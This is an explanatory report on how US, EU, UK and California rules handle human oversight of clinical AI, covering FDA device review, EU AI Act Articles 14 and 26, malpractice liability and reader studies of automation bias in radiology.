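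A chat that starts with general information can end in instructions, so the FDA is considering whole conversations. When software decides who needs urgent care, the agency counts both missed emergencies and false alarms. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would miss few heart attacks, but it would cause needless care and anxiety, and patients would learn to ignore it.

### UpDoc, a language model on a short leash

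UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is an example of a supervised language-model function. The FDA (2025) cleared it on December 23, 2025 (K253281). *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (McGuireWoods, 2026) reports that the app's maker announced the clearance in June 2026 as the first for software that uses patient-facing large language models.

A clinician first sets the treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by voice or chat if they like, and the app tells them what to take next. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover,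 the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

The clinician supervises by writing the rules beforehand and monitoring the data afterwards, but does not approve each dose. The main strength of this arrangement is probably that it doesn't depend on anyone catching a bad recommendation in the moment. However, the input can still be wrong. If the language model recorded a spoken reading of 118 as 180, the algorithm would calculate a dose for the wrong number, and the clinician might see the error only later, if at all.

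The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes the app as an "aid in optimizing insulin management". It lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and relies on software documentation, usability testing with patients and clinicians, and equivalence to an older insulin calculator called d-Nav. The summary does not mention a language model. The FDA also preapproved a list of changes that UpDoc may make without a new notification, such as adding languages or updating the maximum dose a clinician can set, provided the dosing logic stays deterministic.

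The FDA may not classify UpDoc as a generative AI device. In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised one. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA briefing paper, reserves the term for devices in which generative AI is "integral" to the output or functionality. The agency may have excluded UpDoc because it regards the conversation as a way of entering data. Either way, UpDoc is weak precedent for a product whose language model decides on the treatment.

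### Testing the device like a doctor

When a device lets a language model answer open-ended questions, it can't be tested on every possible input. The FDA proposes a competency assessment instead, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Medical boards test doctors on a range of skills and then rely on supervised practice, rather than examining them on every patient they might meet.

The maker would begin by benchmarking the finished product with a large set of tests outside the clinic, using it as patients or clinicians would. Innolitics lists ten elements, which cover safety, clinical proficiency, performance across different inputs and groups of people, and how systems behave when they carry out several steps on their own. Several elements concern the clinician's review. A device should express uncertainty and defer to a clinician when appropriate, communicate without encouraging automation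 bias, and stop for human approval before irreversible actions.

Clinical confirmation would follow, and it would be more rigorous for riskier devices. The maker could run the device on past patients' data or use shadow deployment, in which the device works on live cases but nobody treating the patient sees its output. The maker could also test the device with actors playing patients, have clinicians grade its answers to real cases, or run a prospective study, which the FDA would not require for every device.

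Shadow deployment can show how often the device is wrong, but not how clinicians would respond to its errors, because they never see those errors. Clinicians who grade answers are looking for mistakes, so they will probably find more than a busy doctor would.

The proposed standard also differs from that of a reader study, which tests whether doctors perform better with the software. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reports that the agency might compare the device itself with the consensus of a clinician panel or with "a median clinician in practice". A device could do well on that comparison without anyone learning whether a median clinician can supervise it.

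### What the comments dispute

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) and agrees about "talk to your doctor". But it wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on the grid, because it fears that small differences in how products are described will lead to large differences in how they are regulated. The FDA's 24-hour cardiovascular example for decision support suggests that this concern is fair.

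The Chamber also opposes treating patient-facing functions as riskier by default. It argues that the FDA should look at how an output leads to clinical action, including whether a qualified human reviews it first. This is closer to the FDA's position than it sounds, because the agency's concern is that patients often receive output that no qualified person has reviewed. The Chamber would also replace "competency" with tests of specific tasks, because it thinks the word implies a general, human-like ability. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that medical groups want developers rather than doctors held responsible for these devices.

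Perhaps the most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, which could include independent clinicians reviewing samples of its output. Innolitics favours this trade, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a product, whereas monitoring can reveal failures nobody predicted. It also has a commercial interest in cheaper authorisations. Lenz points out that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

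Lunde (2026) reviewed 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025, and could link only 34 of them (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Of those 34, twelve had posted results, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The other devices may have had different evidence, such as reader studies on old scans, and a tool that measures an organ has little need for a mortality study. But makers have seldom produced evidence from prospective trials once their products were on sale, so a promise of later monitoring would need deadlines and a penalty for missing them.

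## What human oversight do European rules require?

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021, covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis, prognosis, treatment or another medical purpose, even if a clinician can check the output. The AI Act adds a duty to make human oversight possible. For AI in medical devices, that duty starts on August 2, 2028, but a reform now before EU lawmakers could remove it before then.

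### How the MDR classes software

The MDR has four risk classes: I (lowest), IIa, IIb and III. Makers of class I software generally certify it themselves. From class IIa upwards, a notified body has to assess the maker before the product goes on sale. Notified bodies are independent organisations that national authorities designate for this work.

Rule 11, in an annex to the MDR, determines the class of most medical software. The class depends on the decisions people make with the software's information and the harm those decisions could cause.

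| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Informs decisions that could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| Informs decisions that could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Monitors bodily processes | IIa, or IIb if a change in vital signs could mean immediate danger |
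| Anything else | I |

Read literally, Rule 11 would put much software in class III, because a wrong diagnosis can kill in many fields of medicine. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which national authorities agree on how to apply the regulation, softened this reading in 2019. Its grid classifies software by how serious the patient's condition is and how far the software's information determines what happens next. For a patient in a critical condition, software that makes the diagnosis is in class III, software that drives the clinician's decisions is in class IIb, and software that only informs those decisions is in class IIa. A clinician's involvement can therefore lower the class, but nothing in the grid falls below IIa.

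The MDR also requires makers to reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible, taking into account users' knowledge, training and working environment. The instructions must cover the product's purpose, intended users, performance, remaining risks and any special training it requires. Makers must control risks first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and last through information for users, so they can't just warn users about a risk they could have designed out.

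If a clinician follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, that could count as a use error, but the MDR never mentions automation bias. The MDCG (2025) acknowledges that the regulation doesn't explicitly address risks specific to AI.

### One product under both systems

Some software compares a new prescription with the patient's other drugs and warns of dangerous interactions. In the United States, this software isn't a device if it meets the four criteria for non-device clinical decision support (CDS), so its maker can sell it without FDA review.

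The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar product in *Snitem* in December 2017. Philips sold hospital software that helped doctors prescribe by flagging contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The court held that this function made the software a medical device, even though it did not act directly on the body. Philips wanted this result because it would spare the product a separate French certification. The case arose under an older directive, but the MDR defines a device at least as broadly.

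Under Rule 11, the interaction checker would be in class IIa or higher, so its maker would need a notified body, a clinical evaluation and a system for monitoring the product after launch. If the software learned its warnings from data, rather than applying a list that experts wrote, it would also be a high-risk AI system under the AI Act.

Showing the doctor a reference for each warning can determine whether US law regulates the checker, but not whether EU law does. The European approach costs makers more, but a clinical evaluation can test for missing warnings, which the US exemption doesn't address.

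### Which products Article 14 covers

Medical AI is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess it. In practice, this covers most AI devices in class IIa or above.

Ordinary class I software isn't high-risk, and neither is AI that a hospital builds for its own use under the MDR's in-house exemption. The MDCG confirms this for in-house devices, because no notified body assesses them, and promises further guidance. So a hospital that develops its own sepsis predictor may have no duties under Article 14, while the maker of a commercial predictor does.

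### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the maker, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures should suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the product or specify steps for the organisation that uses it. Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

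The overseer should understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it, well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected performance. For example, a radiologist who knows that a fracture detector's maker tested it only on adults can give little weight to a negative result on a child's wrist. Knowing the system's limitations helps less in catching an isolated error on a typical patient.

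Article 14 requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias. It singles out systems that provide recommendations for human decisions, which include most medical AI. The provider only has to make this awareness possible, and might argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough. But a doctor who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong answer, and experiments are needed to show whether training reduces the bias.

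**Interpreting the output correctly**

A score of 0.8 might mean an 80% probability of cancer, or it might be a high value on a scale that the developer chose. A clinician who confuses the two could order an unnecessary biopsy. The MDCG expects makers to ensure that users can understand the "logic, limitations, and behaviour" of a device's AI components, which is a demanding standard for a neural network.

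The overseer must be free, in any situation, to decide not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This rules out a triage product that doesn't let anyone change the priority it assigned. It doesn't clearly rule out a product that lets doctors accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written justification to reject it, although that design would probably discourage busy doctors from overriding bad advice.

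The overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, using a stop button or similar means that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This matters more for a machine that acts on a patient than for software that marks a scan. But stopping can also be dangerous. The MDCG gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical system, which should be designed so that a person cannot intervene in a critical part of the operation if that would leave the patient at risk.

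The last paragraph of Article 14 is much stricter, but it covers only systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU lawmakers were therefore willing to prescribe a checking procedure when they thought the risk justified it, but they did not prescribe one for cancer diagnosis.

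### What the hospital has to do

Article 26 puts duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI under its own authority. For medical AI, this will usually be a hospital or practice. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system's performance, report problems and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative.

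If a junior doctor needs a consultant's permission to depart from the software's advice, the hospital has arguably assigned oversight to someone without the required authority. Article 26 doesn't mention workload, but a hospital that allowed its radiologists ten seconds per scan would struggle to show that it gave them the necessary support.

The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) points out that the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has no concept of a deployer and so imposes none of the deployer's duties. The MDR does define a "user", but this is the individual professional or layperson who handles the device. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) warns against treating "user" and "deployer" as equivalent.

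Both laws address training. The MDR requires manufacturers to state what special training a device requires. The MDCG adds that makers of high-risk AI should advise on education that helps users interpret the output, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary training. Article 4 of the Act sets a separate duty on general AI literacy, which also covers low-risk systems. EU lawmakers weakened this duty in 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but nobody has to reach a specific level.

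### How the joint guidance fits the two laws together

In June 2025 the MDCG and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed MDCG 2025-6, a non-binding set of questions and answers on the MDR and the AI Act. MDCG 2025-6 states that both laws apply at once and that makers should meet them with one set of paperwork. Makers can add human oversight to the quality and risk management systems they already run under the MDR, and the notified body checks compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act during its normal device assessment.

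The MDCG treats human oversight as another risk control, subject to the MDR's fixed order for applying such controls. This reading is sensible because it should stop manufacturers from relying on clinicians to catch errors that better design would prevent. For instance, if a model often fails on blurred images, the manufacturer should make it reject those images before asking radiologists to be careful.

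The guidance also lists human oversight among the matters that makers of high-risk AI have to validate. A notified body could therefore ask for evidence that clinicians notice the product's mistakes, such as a reader study with separate results for the cases the AI got wrong. But the MDCG doesn't name a test or threshold, so a maker could probably offer a usability study instead.

For devices in classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies examine the technical documentation of only a representative sample of a manufacturer's products. The same sampling rules apply to high-risk AI, so a notified body may never look closely at how a particular product supports human oversight.

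### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027, the date MDCG 2025-6 still gives. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were running late. Cuatrecasas reports that the new date for AI in regulated products is August 2, 2028. The delay covers both the hospital's duties under Article 26 and the maker's under Article 14.

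A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can also keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. The AI Act's original wording gives this exemption to "operators", a term that includes deployers, so hospitals using these products would probably be exempt from Article 26 too. Well into the 2030s, clinicians could be working with AI that was not designed to meet Article 14, although frequently updated software will lose the exemption sooner.

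The Omnibus also lets the Commission set aside individual AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. According to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Commission must adopt these measures by August 2, 2027, and may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. This includes Article 14 but not Article 26, so hospitals would still have to assign staff to oversight even if the Commission decided that the MDR made Article 14 redundant.

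Another amendment narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or user assistance. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects this to exempt purely ancillary device features from the high-risk rules. The amendment should make little difference to diagnostic software, which is high-risk because the software is itself the device.

### The proposal to put device law first

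On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of the MDR that would go much further. It would move the MDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's annex of EU product laws. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A laws. For products under Section B laws, almost none of the AI Act applies directly, and the product law has to supply any AI requirements.

| | Current law, from August 2028 | Commission's proposal |
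|---|---|---|
| Maker's duty to design for oversight (Article 14) | Applies directly | The Commission takes it into account when it writes device rules |
| Hospital's duty to staff oversight (Article 26) | Applies directly | No equivalent in device law |
| Class of most medical software | IIa or above | Mainly class I |

The last row comes from Noerr's *European Commission proposes reforms to MDR and IVDR* (2026), which reports that the Commission wants to put software mainly in class I to make it easier to market. This change may matter as much as the move between sections. Medical AI is high-risk only if a notified body has to assess it, and the Commission would have to consider the AI Act's requirements only for high-risk devices. Software that dropped to class I and no longer needed a notified body could therefore lose both the outside assessment and any legal requirement for human oversight.

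The Bundesärztekammer supports simplifying the MDR but objects to this change. The Commission would only have to "take into account" the AI Act's requirements, a phrase that would also permit weaker ones. The association wants lawmakers to write human oversight and the deployer's duties into the MDR. If lawmakers make the change anyway, it asks that the AI Act keep applying until the replacement rules are in force, since patients would otherwise have less protection.

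Manufacturers have wanted this change for years. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe says it is disappointed that the Omnibus exempted industrial AI but kept medical devices under the AI Act. Parliament had proposed moving all the Section A product laws to Section B, but the final text moved only the machinery law. MedTech Europe argues that putting the AI requirements into device law would avoid overlapping obligations and keep safety standards high, and it sees the MDR reform as a second chance to achieve this.

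The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection organisations, takes the opposite view and warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. In September it accused the reform's supporters of contradicting themselves, asking in its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) whether they meant to demand AI tests while deleting AI rules. Some of its members are notified bodies that charge manufacturers for assessments, so both sides have a financial interest.

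The complaint that the AI Act duplicates the MDR is reasonable for risk management and quality systems, which both laws regulate in detail. It is weaker for Article 14 of the AI Act, since the MDR deals with oversight only indirectly, through its rules on use errors. It is wrong for Article 26, which requires hospitals to staff oversight, because device law has no such requirement.

Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on December 3, 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. National health ministers adopted the Council's position on December 8, as SigmaLive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026) reported from Cyprus. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband welcomes some progress in the ministers' text but criticises it for lowering safety requirements for AI. The 2028 date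 and the duties that come with it remain the law until Parliament and the Council agree on a final version.

### What Article 14 can secure

If Article 14 takes effect as written, it should get rid of some bad products, because makers will have to explain what their software can't do and produce output that clinicians can interpret and are free to reject. Together with Article 26, it will also require hospitals to put someone in charge of monitoring any high-risk system they install. These are improvements over the US exemption, which puts no duty on hospitals.

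Neither article sets a catch rate or requires anyone to measure one. The maker and the hospital could both comply with the law even if the radiologist accepts every result the software gives. She may be well trained, have full authority to override the software, understand its limitations and have read about automation bias, but her catch rate and wrongful override rate are both zero, so the error rate after review is the same as the AI's own.

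Article 14 doesn't require a performance test for human oversight, though technical standards could add one. The only detail it gives on what effective oversight involves for medical AI is the list of five abilities in its fourth paragraph, which all concern what the overseer is able to do. A court might still read the article more broadly, because it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" and says that oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health. If the court decided that oversight which never catches anything isn't effective, the law would come close to the European Data Protection Supervisor's standard of a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

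The AI Act's rules on accuracy have a similar gap. Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate the system is, so a hospital will know how often the AI was wrong in testing, but not necessarily how often a radiologist working with the AI was wrong.

Hospitals could work out some of this themselves. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, and a hospital could compare the AI's outputs with its clinicians' final decisions to see how often they override it. An override rate near zero would be a warning sign in a product known to make mistakes. To find out whether the overrides were correct, the hospital would also need the true diagnosis. Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor how the system operates, but few would read that as requiring them to track how often their own doctors override it.

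### How the UK compares

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so no general statute requires makers of medical AI to design for human oversight or hospitals to provide staff for it. Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 derive from the EU directives that the MDR replaced. They contain nothing like Rule 11, and makers have sold much diagnostic software there as class I devices that they certified themselves. In 2022 the government announced plans to move such software into higher classes.

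The UK, like the EU, regulates software with a medical purpose as a medical device even if a clinician can check its output. Northern Ireland applies the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and Great Britain accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark. British hospitals may therefore use products designed to meet the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but have no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent person to oversee them.

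## What duties and liability fall on the clinician who reviews AI advice?

The rules described so far mostly bind software makers, apart from Article 26 of the AI Act. Other laws bind the clinicians, hospitals and insurers that use the software, and affect how carefully people check its output.

### Insurance denials in California

Health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, and some use software to assess coverage requests. Under California's SB 1120, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide that care isn't medically necessary. Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review and Management* reports that the governor signed the bill on September 28, 2024. The law took effect on January 1, 2025.

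*California SB 1120* (California Legislature, 2024) covers decisions made before, during or after treatment. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. In *Healthcare AI 2025*, Brown and Grimm (2025) read the requirement for a human decision as covering approvals too, although a wrong approval is much less likely to hurt a patient. A health plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime (California Legislature, 2025).

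SB 1120 now requires an insurer's doctor to consider each patient's circumstances, but it sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require insurers to measure how often reviewers correct the software. Senator Becker's office defended the bill on the ground that an algorithm doesn't fully know a patient's history and needs, though an insurer's doctor may not know them either. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said its software was simple sorting technology, not AI. A doctor working at the reported speed could hardly have considered each patient's circumstances.

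### AI-written messages to patients

California's AB 3030, also in effect since January 1, 2025, covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. *California § 1339.75* (California Legislature, 2024) requires each message to include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills.

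BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare* explains that neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. A clinic can therefore drop the notice by having a nurse review each draft, and the patient may never learn that software wrote it. This is reasonable if the nurse catches the errors. If the nurse skims the draft and misses a wrong dose, the patient gets that dose without the notice that might have prompted a question.

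Morgan Lewis' *California law requiring disclaimers by healthcare providers using GenAI will affect providers* (2024) reports that California's two medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the disclaimer law, while clinics and hospitals face the usual penalties for licensed facilities.

### Discrimination by decision support

A federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, forbids health organisations that receive federal money to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools" on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. It covers both software that the FDA regulates as a device and software that the FDA exempts. It also covers paper flowcharts used for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

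The organisation must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use variables that measure one of these characteristics, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. For example, a hospital whose kidney-function formula adjusts for race would have to identify the formula and consider replacing it. The rule took effect for these tools on May 1, 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). It was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026, under *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*.

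Clinician review doesn't exempt a tool from the rule. This is sensible, because a doctor who sees one patient at a time can't easily notice that a score is too low for a whole group. But the duty to search covers only tools that measure a protected characteristic directly. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) showed that software can disadvantage Black patients without using race at all. The algorithm in the study used past medical spending to estimate need, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The general ban might still cover such a tool, but a hospital that searched only for race variables wouldn't find it.

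### Malpractice in four outcomes

A patient who sues a US doctor for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor failed to meet the standard of care and that this failure caused an injury. The standard of care is roughly what a competent doctor in the same field would have done. Relying on software isn't a defence in itself.

Suppose a man has a blood clot in his leg. The software predicts that he will bleed easily, so it recommends half the standard dose of a blood thinner.

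| Software's advice | Doctor's response | What happens | Doctor's legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | He recovers on half the dose | No injury, so no claim |
| Wrong | Follows it | Half the dose is too weak and the clot reaches his lungs | Exposed, because she departed from standard care |
| Right | Rejects it | He bleeds badly on the standard dose | Safer, because she gave standard care, but his lawyer will cite the software's warning |
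| Wrong | Rejects it | He recovers on the standard dose | No injury, so no claim |

If the software had recommended the standard dose instead, a court would view the two bad outcomes differently. A doctor who followed wrong advice would have given standard care, but one who rejected correct advice would have departed from both standard care and the software's recommendation.

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded that doctors are usually safest from liability when they give standard care, whatever the software recommends. They warned that this encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes any advice that improves on standard care.

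The standard can change, however. If most hospitals adopt a tool because it prevents deaths, a doctor who ignores it may fall below the standard. The AMA's *AI state advocacy policy priorities* treats liability for both using and not using AI as an issue. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a brief in JAMA Health Forum that calls the doctor's position "no-win", because doctors are expected to rely on opaque tools yet remain fully accountable for the outcome.

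Malpractice law is also a weak way to improve clinician review, because a court looks at one decision that ended badly. It doesn't measure how often the doctor catches AI errors or wrongly overrides correct advice, and the doctor in the last row gets no credit for the error she caught.

### How jurors judge the doctor

Many malpractice cases settle, but lawyers consider what a jury would do when they negotiate. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer ran an online experiment on potential jurors, using a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four scenarios and judged the physician's liability. In each scenario, the AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed as a result.

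When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care gave physicians no similar protection. So these participants didn't favour standard care as strongly as the legal analysis above would predict.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues had 1,334 participants read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682). The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who answered no.

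| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the finding | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the finding in every version. When the AI had flagged it, the share of participants siding against the radiologist was higher than with no AI, by 16.6 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 points for the cancer. An AI that also missed the finding gave the radiologist little protection, since the differences from the no-AI condition were small enough to be due to chance.

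Participants blamed a radiologist more for wrongly overriding the AI than for failing to catch its error. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept doubtful flags. She would miss fewer of the cancers that the software finds but send more healthy people for further tests. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a similar research finding, that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

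Telling participants how often the AI's flags are false removed the extra blame in the brain-bleed case. The effect was much smaller in the cancer case and could have been due to chance. A defence lawyer would still have good reason to present the AI's error rates, so hospitals have one more reason to know them.

Participants in both experiments read short scenarios and answered individually. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. The comparisons between conditions are more informative, because the researchers varied the AI's role at random.

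### Who should answer for a wrong recommendation?

Patients can also sue the maker. The Supreme Court has blocked most state-law claims over devices that passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Most AI devices are instead cleared through the 510(k) route, and claims over those can generally go ahead. Makers have other defences. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product" under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. In most states, a maker can also meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient.

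In October 2026, groups representing doctors and other providers asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. According to Vaidya, they argued that developers are best equipped to evaluate these devices. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) describes a similar call for manufacturer accountability from a telehealth lobbying group.

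The AMA followed with a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health organisations. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to serve as the safeguard against patient harm from AI when so much of a tool's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Such a clause may require a customer to cover the vendor's legal losses even if the vendor's software caused the harm.

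Developers reply that users control how a tool is applied. A hospital chooses which patients to use it on, where its alerts appear and how much time staff have to check them. A maker can't stop a doctor from using an adult fracture detector on a child. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly argues that a device's risk depends partly on how much users rely on it.

This is a fair argument against making developers pay for every bad outcome, but it better supports holding hospitals responsible than holding individual doctors responsible. A radiologist usually doesn't choose the software, set its alert threshold or decide how many scans she has to read in a day. The argument also doesn't cover a model that gives a wrong answer when a hospital uses it as the developer intended.

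Responsibility after launch is particularly unclear. The technology trade group CTA told the FDA that few established protocols specify who should monitor generative tools once they are in use, although it warned against burdensome mandates. Many products also use another company's language model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that under one idea in the FDA's August discussion paper, the model's developer could file information about the model with the agency, but the device's maker would still have to show that the device is safe and effective.

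In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If an organisation requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be held responsible for the resulting errors.

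The proposed shield could weaken clinician review, because doctors who can't be sued for following the software have less reason to question it. Its protection depends largely on how the words "as intended" are read. Many devices are intended to aid a clinician's own reading, so a doctor who accepted a result without looking at the scan arguably didn't use the device as intended. Lawmakers could require doctors to check the result properly to qualify for the shield. But makers could then argue after every accident that the doctor hadn't done so, which would leave her exposed to lawsuits again. Some makers of autonomous devices avoid this dispute by accepting liability themselves.

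### What changes in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on a hospital's computer or in the cloud, and also covers AI systems. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

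Liability is strict, so an injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a wrong output doesn't by itself make software defective. For example, a cancer detector with a stated sensitivity of 90% will miss some cancers even when it works as described.

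Several provisions make it easier for patients to prove their case. If a patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the maker refuses, or if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. It must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions. It remains liable for defects that arise after the sale through updates or continued learning under its control.

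Article 13 may be the most important provision for clinician review. Under it, a maker's liability to the patient is not reduced even if someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If defective software and a radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient can recover full compensation from the maker, which can then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

The directive can also apply to hospitals, because its definition of a manufacturer includes an organisation that develops a product for its own use. A hospital that builds its own sepsis predictor may fall outside Article 14 of the AI Act, as described earlier, but still face strict liability if the predictor is defective and harms a patient.

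Clinicians who merely use a product remain subject to national malpractice law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some against organisations that use AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

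## How often do radiologists and dermatologists follow wrong AI advice?

Reader studies can measure how often doctors catch an AI's mistakes if the researchers know which of its answers were wrong. Some researchers plant wrong advice, while others use a real AI system and look separately at the cases it got wrong. When doctors saw the advice from the start, they usually corrected about half of the errors or fewer. Wrong advice seems to have misled them less when they had to give their own diagnosis first.

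### Planted errors in mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but that the researchers had chosen. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale that runs from a normal mammogram to one that very probably shows cancer. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

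The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment, and the other two follow from them.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong (catch rate) | Wrongful override rate | Errors per 100 cases after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29 |

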